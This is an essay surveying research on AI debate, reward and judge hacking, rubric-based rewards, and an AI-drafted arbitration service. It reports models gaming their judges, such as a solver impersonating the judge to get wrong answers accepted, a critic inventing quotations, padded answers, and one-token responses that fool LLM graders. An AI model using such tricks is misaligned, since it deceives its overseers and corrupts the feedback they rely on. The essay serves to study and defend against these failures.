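A judge who can't check an argument may evaluate it by how it sounds. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far this can shift a verdict, using four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one model accuses the real culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. The judge reads the debate but not the story.

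For every story the researchers wrote one ordinary debate and sixteen altered ones, 68 in all. In an altered debate, one side used one of four techniques:

- It made its speeches longer.
- It used technical-sounding jargon.
- It argued fallaciously, for instance by setting up a false choice.
- It exploited anchoring, people's tendency to hold on to the first thing they hear.

Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the technique and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the truth.

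Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so moving a technique from one side to the other changed each side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The results support an overall effect but don't show which techniques work.

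The researchers had also screened the altered debates by having six language models judge each one. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. So 8.6 points is probably too high for randomly chosen rhetoric. It may be more accurate for a debater that has learned from many verdicts which tricks succeed, as could happen under the kind of training studied in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

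A more serious limitation is that the opponent never got to respond. When the researchers altered one side's speeches, they kept the other side's exactly as they were in the ordinary debate, so nobody could point out the false choice or ask what the jargon meant. The case for debate rests on such replies. The experiment therefore shows that people can be swayed by these techniques when nobody objects, but not how much an objection would help. It might help, since the 88 people who correctly identified the side using a technique voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But those 88 may just have been more careful readers.

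Participants found the culprit more often when his accuser spoke first, 63% of the time against 41%. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could have arisen because the first two stories were easier. Overall, participants were right only about half the time. Those whose written explanations concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%.

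### What if the debaters try to agree?

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues doubt that a weak judge should choose between two clever arguments at all. In their protocol, two models that have reached different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They have up to five turns, and the judge sees the result.

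The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Averaged over two weak judges and two pairs of advisers, the results were:

| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

After a debate, these judges were about as accurate as a coin toss between the two proposed answers, and less accurate than when they read two separate pieces of advice. The weakest judges benefited most from collaborative discussion. With one pair of advisers, discussion beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges, but debate was ahead by about three points for the stronger ones, who could presumably follow the arguments.

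This is hardly good judging, because the advisers were effectively making the decisions. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A judge that ignored the discussion and always sided with the stronger adviser would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the discussion, though it would have to know which adviser was stronger.

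Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest, in which case asking them to agree may be sensible. But if both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", nobody is left to object. Debate was meant for advisers the judge can't trust, and asking such advisers to agree gives up the main safeguard against them.

### Could debate teach a judge what the verdict is for?

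These experiments vary what the judge has read, how able it is, what it believed beforehand and how persuasively the debaters talk, but not what the verdict is for. The question and what counts as a right answer are fixed before the debate starts. For example, the right answer may depend on whether a program passes the hidden tests or whether a suspect committed the crime. So the experiments are about the judge's knowledge of the subject, and they give only indirect evidence about whether it needs to understand the dispute's purpose.

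The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose suggest when debate might help a judge take account of a dispute's purpose. The museum curator's rubric left out obscurity, but a critic could point out that the curator had asked for obscure artifacts, and the judge could check by rereading the request. In the dispute over the charity's reserves, a critic could object that the reader is a bank, but a judge that has never seen the bank's letter can't check this. It can only decide whom to believe, as the unsuccessful judges did. This suggests that a debate can draw the judge's attention to a purpose, but the judge must already have enough information to confirm it. That is a conjecture, since Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with answers that a program could check.

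One by-product of their work comes closer. They also ran debates on BigCodeBench, another collection of programming tasks, and the debaters' arguments exposed tasks whose tests didn't match their written descriptions. A program could do what such a description asked and still fail the tests. The debaters had in effect found divergent cases. The human researchers then audited the tasks, worked out what each should have required, and built a corrected collection.

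A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Judges could read the same debate about the charity's accounts with one line changed, telling them either that the reader wants to know what the charity owns or that the reader is the bank. A judge who gave the same verdict on the roof legacy in both versions would not be using the purpose of the accounts to decide. In a third version, researchers could remove the line and see whether either debater asked who wanted the number.

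## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy such a judge?

Unlike the debaters described so far, a model in training learns from the judge's verdict, because whatever scores well becomes more common in its later answers. If the judge makes a mistake in the model's favor, training makes the model more likely to cause the same mistake again. When a model raises its reward without doing the intended task any better, researchers call it reward hacking. They call it judge hacking when the model does this by exploiting a flaw in the judge.

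### Learning from pairs of answers

The Bradley–Terry model turns a reward model's scores for two answers into the probability that one beats the other. If the winning answer scores r₁ and the losing one r₂, the probability of that result is P = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −ln P over all the pairs that people have judged. Suppose the reward model gives the winner 1 point and the loser 2. Then P is 27%, and −ln P is 1.31. Training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.73 here. If the scores had been reversed, 1 − P would have been only 0.27, because the reward model would already have ranked the answers correctly.

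Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs because longer answers tended to contain more useful detail. A reward model that could detect only length would learn to score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. That is a reasonable estimate for the answers people compared, but the reward model would give the same 0.4 points to an answer made longer by padding, so a model in training could raise its score by padding its answers.

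### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

Suppose a model answers 30% of problems correctly and gives an ordinary wrong answer to nearly all the rest. Once in a thousand attempts, it gives a wrong answer with some feature that makes the judge accept it every time. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones. For simplicity, suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by the judge's acceptance rate for it, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%.

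| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers that use the trick | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% | 94% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 99.9% |

Real training is messier, but this shows why the early results can look so good. The judge's accuracy falls from 90% to about 1%, even though it treats each kind of answer as it did at the start, because almost all the answers it now sees are the kind that fools it. The comparison between judges who follow wording and judges who follow purpose assumed a fixed share of divergent cases, d. If the answers that fool the judge satisfy its instructions but defeat their purpose, the model being judged can raise d by producing more of them.

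A model can only learn a trick that it sometimes stumbles on. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a math judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One model began exploiting this at training step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model left out the box only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned the trick. So a serious flaw in a judge can go unnoticed for a long time, until someone trains a model with slightly different habits.

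### A colon as a correct answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case they found when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had to classify the response as correct or incorrect. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) and consisted only of phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", but the judge kept marking them correct.

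The researchers then gave ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges. On one collection of questions from many subjects, the judges accepted them this often:

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
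| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The last two judges look fairly safe, but GPT-o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another set of questions. In the earlier example, a trick that worked once in a thousand attempts was enough.

These judges were given the correct answer, so a lack of subject knowledge doesn't explain their mistake. Neither the wording nor the purpose of their instructions gave any reason to accept a colon, so this isn't a case where the two diverge. The judges failed to apply the instructions at all. Removing the question from the prompt reduced the problem considerably. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the response without checking it properly. That would also fit the finding that larger judges were often more vulnerable.

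The researchers largely repaired the flaw by training judges on more examples. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten responses and matched people's judgments as well as before. But this repair addresses a trick that somebody had already found. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that judges without special preparation are still easy for a model in training to exploit, even on grade-school math.

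### Rubrics as rewards

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes much reward hacking to reducing a complicated goal to a single number, and it lists rubrics among the remedies. Developers now use rubric scores as rewards for tasks with no simple way to verify an answer, such as medical advice and scientific explanation. A rubric probably closes some loopholes, but it also gives the model a fixed list of criteria to aim at.

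In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Scores from both judges rose at first. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models in 2023.

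A criterion such as "well-organized" appears in many rubrics and stays the same throughout training. A model can satisfy it by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. To keep any shortcut from working every time, the researchers ignored a random part of each rubric at each training step. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. This slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On scientific questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped.

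In such cases, the judge may have misread the rubric, or the rubric may have left something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

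At each check, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by the whole panel. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typically, the judge credited a criterion when the answer met only one of its two requirements, or credited a claim that the answer only hinted at. A more capable judge makes fewer of these mistakes, much as GPT-4o did when it had an expert's answers to the finance questions.

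But using a more capable judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. The panel compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

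About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding something. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. The rubrics' wording therefore diverges from their purpose in many cases, and a judge that reads a rubric more accurately will follow its wording more faithfully in those cases too. But misreading a rubric and gaps in the rubric itself aren't wholly separate problems, since the strong judge also roughly halved the loss in overall quality. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures might not hold up.

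### "My baby has a fever"

Even good criteria can produce a bad reward if the judge just adds up the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical rubrics of this kind. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," it replied with almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that a referral should not be buried in a long text.

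Suppose a rubric has thirty criteria of equal weight. Telling the parent whether to go to the hospital then counts no more than reminding them to give fluids. The hospital decision takes clinical reasoning, while the reminder is easy, so a model can miss the decision and make up the points on easier criteria. Before any training, the researchers checked for this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

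To remedy this, they sorted the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's marks only if it meets all of that group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, so an answer that would delay urgent care, for example, forfeits the marks for that group.

| Model | Score on the kind of rubric used in training | Score on the physicians' separate criteria |
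|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added marks | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them produced most of this improvement, with a score of 34.9 on the physicians' criteria. Halving the maximum answer length had almost no effect (27.1). A model graded all these answers, though physicians wrote the criteria in the last column. The grouped version still does much worse than the untrained model on those criteria, because marks from different groups add up, so the model still gains by writing more.

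Whoever groups the criteria has to know which failures other merits can't make up for, and that depends on what the advice is for. Adding up the marks can work, though. Appropriateness rose by 16 points when the researchers trained models the same way on writing tasks.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the gaps in a rubric before training starts. One model looks for a bad answer that gets full marks. In the paper's example, the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia passes. A second model confirms that the answer is defective, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process runs for up to seven rounds. The finished rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

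The model that confirms the defect has to decide from the user's request and its context, not from the rubric, whether the answer does what the user wanted. If it decides correctly, the judge used in training can apply the improved rubric without making that decision again. But the confirming model can only find failures that the request reveals.

### Training with an opponent

A developer can train the model against a critic that points out the model's mistakes to the judge, instead of improving the rubric. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, tests this on competition mathematics. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them for the reward only in one comparison run, so they could track whether the model was learning mathematics or learning to persuade the judge.

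The model in training was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The model in training was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but soon became better. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older model to supervise a newer, more capable one.

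In the baseline, the model plays only Alice, who writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In debate, the same model also plays Bob, who reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. Both can reason privately before writing. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes for her, and Bob's is the remaining share, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25.

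In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to impersonate the judge or an approving Bob in her solutions. About 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of these solutions concerned a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on the pile in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. But she assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first. It might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive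 after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of letters 1 to 7 are left, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

Alice then wrote in her solution that "Bob can't find flaws", although this version had no Bob, and predicted an "Easy win." The judge restated her argument, called it sound and accepted 128.

### What the critic changed

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer. Alice also reached a slightly higher peak on problems that she hadn't trained on:

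| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and training on the correct answers, or about 45%. The researchers care more that accuracy then held steady. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when the baseline's accuracy has peaked, so she can't stop its training at the right moment.

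Debate used a learning rate four times lower and devoted only half of each training batch to improving Alice's solutions. This slower training may partly explain why its performance held up. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is.

One debate from late in training shows how a critic can help a judge that can't solve the problem. Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. Bob objected, in fewer than 100 words, that at this limit a certain equation has only one real solution, but the problem requires three. The judge tried several ways to find the true minimum and failed, but it was able to check Bob's objection, found it correct and ruled against Alice. This is close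 to how debate is supposed to work in theory. It also meets the conditions Elasky and colleagues proposed, since the critic knew more and the judge checked the objection.

Simpler remedies didn't work. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, Alice hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. When they made her write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply. A critic that wasn't learning alongside Alice didn't help either.

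The team also trained some models on only a fifth of the problems. These models' skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than their skill at mathematics. The researchers suggest that this is because a judge has much the same blind spots on every question, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on many others.

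### A judge that can hardly do the math

In another experiment, the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve any of the harder problems itself. The baseline quickly went wrong, a critique helped, and a rebuttal from Alice helped further. With both, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, presumably because it already did well enough without one.

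Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capitals. When no one could contradict him, the judge was easily swayed. Alice's rebuttals used much the same style, but the judge began paying attention to the mathematics again. An invented quotation is easy to expose because the judge can check the solution and see that the words aren't there.

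Telling the debaters what the exercise was for made little difference, and they ended up doing what the judge rewarded. The standard prompt told Bob that his "primary duty is to the truth" and that he should confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved the same way as a Bob whose prompt told him to attack. In a separate test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because it was easier to win with correct answers.

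### When the critic hacks the judge

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer until he won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the DeepMind team's own summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but the team thinks a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. A word limit is crude, since a subtle error might take 300 words to explain.

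The team accepts that Bob may be a dishonest critic, because developers would use only Alice's first answer after training. His dishonesty is tolerable as long as she learns to write solutions that withstand his attacks. But the judge also has to recognize true claims. The researchers trained a separate Bob using the correct answers, and he became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but learned only slowly to convince the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for him to learn from.

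The DeepMind paper describes a similar experiment with a less reassuring result, in which Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge by raising spurious objections.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse, because training compares solutions with one another and correct ones can still score better than wrong ones. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The judge is now wrong about most correct solutions, but it still accepts them three times as often as wrong ones, so training still favors correct solutions. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the solver would have nothing to learn from.

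The DeepMind researchers think the starting conditions explain much of the difference. Wells and colleagues used problems from an easier collection. Their model could already solve most of them, and their judge could already tell most right answers from wrong ones. The DeepMind researchers suggest that this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so Alice and Bob both still had skills to learn. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty of the problems. The two results may also be more similar than they seem, since DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge until the team limited its words.

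### If people disagree about the goal

Every problem in the DeepMind study had an answer that a program could check. The researchers chose mathematics for that reason, and they say that in other fields it may be much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. Elasky and colleagues likewise don't take their results as evidence about "fuzzier domains without further validation".

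Without a known answer, it is hard to tell whether a model is hacking the judge. The DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful judge as a substitute for the truth. That could work where the more powerful judge knows more, but it may fail where judges apply different criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two strong models to compare science answers from before and after training, without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time, and the other about 90% of the time. A developer would therefore conclude that training had been a great success or a disaster depending on which model she used as her standard.

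A critic would also learn to raise whichever objections win. Suppose Bob objects that Alice's answer about the baby's fever is too long, because a frightened parent would have to read pages of text to find out whether to go to the hospital. A judge that goes by the wording of the original rubric finds no criterion against long answers and gives him no credit. He does better by pointing out that Alice forgot to mention fluids. Alice then learns to mention everything on the list, and her answers get even longer. So with a judge that sticks to the rubric, debate could make the problem worse. No experiment described here has tested this, but the DeepMind result about instructions makes that outcome more likely, since telling Bob to care about the truth didn't stop him from arguing for whatever won.

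A judge that knew what the parent needed could reward the better objection. But Bob could then invent purposes, as he invented quotations. He might claim that parents always want a full list of possible causes, which the judge couldn't check by rereading Alice's answer. The judge would need other evidence of what the answer is for, such as the physicians' criteria or the parent's own words.

The right verdict on length depends on the answer's purpose. On one set of research questions, where covering a lot of ground is part of the goal, the model trained on added marks did slightly better than the one trained on grouped criteria. The habit of writing at length, which fails the parent, is useful to somebody surveying a field, so Bob's complaint about length will sometimes deserve to win and sometimes to lose. If the same judge rewards answers for both readers and can't tell which one is asking,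 Alice will learn whichever habit it rewards more often.

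## When AI helps decide real disputes, who should keep the purpose in view?

The two sides in a legal dispute can address their judge, unlike a parent with a feverish baby, who can't tell a judge model in training what the answer is for. Since November 2025, some disputing parties have been able to choose a process in which an AI makes the first decision.

The American Arbitration Association, a US nonprofit, administers arbitrations, in which the parties accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of a court's. Its AI Arbitrator started with construction disputes between two parties who argue only in writing. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, described it as the first tool a major arbitration body has used to generate awards (arbitrators' decisions). The tool now handles commercial cases too, according to the association's web page *AI Arbitrator*.

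### From claim to award

The claimant pays $2,500, and the other side has ten business days to agree to the process. Neither side can force the other to use it, and the association refunds the fee if the other side refuses. The web page and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) describe what happens once both agree:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarizes them, and the parties check the summaries.
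2. The AI summarizes and analyzes the key issues. A human arbitrator edits the summaries and comments on the analysis.
3. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
4. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, then signs and issues the award.

The parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, though a party can have the arbitrator replaced by raising an objection, such as bias.

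It is a little unclear how much the AI decides. Under the rules, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, but according to the web page, a human always decides the outcome. Both descriptions are accurate if the arbitrator thinks each case through. But she receives a finished draft, and the award is normally due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments, so she could just sign the draft without thinking the case through.

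Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would like to know whether the arbitrator in each case confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. But if arbitrators changed the result in 3% of cases, that could mean either that the drafts were excellent or that the arbitrators trusted them too much. The association could find out which by asking other arbitrators to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the drafts.

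The American Arbitration Association reports that the process is 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper in construction cases. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they may not come from real disputes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association also said that case times could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a much larger cut of 40–50%.

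None of these figures measures whether the awards are right. Pipkin, one of the association's arbitrators, recalls in *From Skeptic to Steward* that he and other construction attorneys tested the AI's outputs during 2025 and that the developers acted on their comments every week. He came to trust the system, but he gives no error rates.

### An email and a footnote

Suppose a building contract requires a contractor who wants payment for extra work to notify the owner by letter within ten days. The clause is meant to give the owner time to object or find somebody cheaper. A contractor named Ruiz sends an email on the third day, and the owner replies "Go ahead." Another contractor, Cole, under the same kind of contract, sends a letter on the ninth day but puts the notice in a footnote on page 140 of the enclosed drawings. Both owners later refuse to pay.

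Ruiz broke the clause's wording but served its purpose, like the guest with the guide dog. Cole did the opposite, like the guest with the parrot.

The criteria for deciding their claims come from the clause the parties wrote and the contract law that legislatures and courts made. That law may excuse the missing letter because the owner agreed to the work, so an AI that denied Ruiz payment for lack of one might be misapplying the law rather than following it strictly. The American Arbitration Association also influences the result. Mayer Brown reports that it trained the AI on more than 1,500 construction awards, and according to the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, it engineers the prompts and restricts the models to defined collections of text.

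An AI could learn from past awards how arbitrators use a clause's purpose. But if one award in twenty involved a divergent case, 1,500 awards would contain only about 75 such cases, spread across every kind of clause that builders and owners argue about.

The rules also restrict the AI and the human arbitrator to the arguments and evidence that the parties submit, including any evidence of purpose. In the Pine Tar Case, the league president telephoned the people who wrote the rule, but an arbitrator in this process can't call the person who drafted the contract. Ruiz will presumably explain what the notice clause is for, since the explanation helps him. But if he has no lawyer and doesn't think of it, the reviewer may know no more about the clause's purpose than the AI does.

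The human arbitrator can depart from the AI's draft for any reason. If the association's procedural rules don't cover a situation, the association or the human arbitrator, not the AI, decides what to do.

The parties have little chance to appeal after the award. They have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. A US court can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias, but the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. If the arbitrator accepts a draft that denies Ruiz payment because he sent an email, Ruiz has probably lost for good. To avoid this, parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

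### Does the law require a human judge?

The US arbitration statute dates from 1925, and it isn't settled whether courts would enforce an award made by an AI alone. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the statute basically requires courts to enforce what the parties agreed to, but that enforcement would be questionable if no human signed off.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute. The case might have clarified this question, but a federal court dismissed it in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The next month, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton thinks federal arbitration law might override a complete ban on AI in arbitration.

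The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it helps judges apply the law or is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, and it requires human oversight of such systems. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how much reliance is too much, and how anyone could detect overreliance if the award contained no obvious mistakes, such as invented citations.

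All of this law is about whether a person made the decision. It doesn't determine whether that person, or the AI that wrote the draft, should go by the wording or the purpose. An arbitrator could read every page, think hard and still refuse Ruiz payment because an email isn't a letter.

### The case for keeping an AI to the wording

If the AI follows the wording, Ruiz can find out before he starts work that he needs to send a letter. He can also contest a mistake easily. If the award wrongly states that his notice came on the twelfth day, he can point to the date on it. A finding that his notice "did not serve the purpose of the clause" is harder to contest, because he has to argue about what two companies wanted when they signed a form that neither may have read closely.

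The American Arbitration Association argues in *The AAA AI Arbitrator* that AI doesn't bring the legal judgment, professional responsibility or institutional accountability of a human arbitrator. The lack of responsibility and accountability is also a reason to limit the AI's discretion, even if its judgment is good. Schauer similarly argues that some officials should not decide certain questions, however well they would answer them.

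The number of cases matters too. A human arbitrator who interprets notice clauses oddly affects the few dozen disputes she hears, but a model that interprets them the same way could affect every dispute it handles, and a developer might change its interpretation without meaning to. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat reports a related warning from Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, about "model drift," in which a model built to fit people's values may later change in ways they would find deeply problematic. A fixed text doesn't prevent drift, but it makes drift easier to notice, because anyone can compare the award with the clause.

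These arguments are strongest for terms like "ten days" and weaker for terms like "letter". Deciding whether a PDF attached to an email is a letter takes some discretion, whichever way the AI answers. An owner who learns that the AI never looks past the wording can also tell contractors "Go ahead" by email all year and then refuse to pay.

### Laws and instructions for machines

A comparison between AI alignment and jurisprudence supports the case for letting an AI weigh purpose. Alignment is the work of getting AI models to follow human requests and values. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that it has the same structure as the study of how judges should decide. In both, people use language to control later decisions that they won't make themselves, in situations nobody predicted.

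A judge with a new case looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it, much as a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Caputo compares the model's answer to a court's holding. Often several extensions fit the earlier decisions equally well, and the judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. Developers try to instill principles in models for a similar reason, since the most likely response to a request for an anthrax recipe might be to provide it.

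Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory of law, in which judges interpret rules through the principles behind them, with Constitutional AI, an alignment method that gives a model written principles. Cass Sunstein's theory, in which judges reason by analogy from one case to the next, is paired with alignment methods that give a model a collection of decided cases. An AI given arbitrators' rulings for Ruiz might extend them to a contractor who sent a text message, without anyone having to write down what the notice clause is for.

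According to Caputo, courts clarify a rule's meaning by applying it to many different cases, and they rely on values more often when a case is unlike earlier ones. Strict rule-following can therefore harm the law as well as the losing party. If judges had always followed only the wording, a clause written when people sent letters would apply in the same way to emails, texts and shared project software, and nobody would have worked out which of them should count under it.

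However, an AI arbitrator does not contribute to the law as a court does. A court publishes its reasons, and later courts can follow them or explain why they won't. The association keeps its awards confidential and doesn't show the AI's analysis even to the parties. If an arbitrator excuses Ruiz, the next contractor who sends an email won't know about the decision.

Caputo also cites a point that should worry purposivists. Hart thought that regulating the future is hard because of "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". When the parties wrote the notice clause, they did not foresee Ruiz's email, and they may not have had a settled purpose that covers it. Perhaps the owner wanted time to object and also wanted signed letters to show the bank. The email serves the first aim but maybe not the second. To decide for Ruiz, a judge would then have to choose which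 aim matters more, and people are reluctant to give a machine that kind of discretion.

### When the parties adapt

In the earlier calculation, where 5% of cases were divergent, the judge who followed the wording made slightly fewer mistakes than a purposive judge who erred in 20% of divergent cases and 5% of ordinary ones. But if the judge always follows the wording, Cole and other contractors, who can also read the contract, have a reason to produce more divergent cases.

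Suppose parties raise the share of cases where the wording and purpose diverge to 20%. The purposive judge then errs in 20% × 20% + 80% × 5% = 8% of all cases, while the judge who follows the wording errs in 20%. But parties can also learn to persuade the purposive judge that a clear rule shouldn't apply to them. If this raises her error rate in ordinary cases to 25%, her total rises to 20% × 20% + 80% × 25% = 24%.

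| What the parties do | Errors if the judge follows the wording | Errors if the judge follows the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| They don't adapt | 5% | 5.75% |
| They exploit gaps in the wording | 20% | 8% |
| They also learn to persuade the purposive judge | 20% | 24% |

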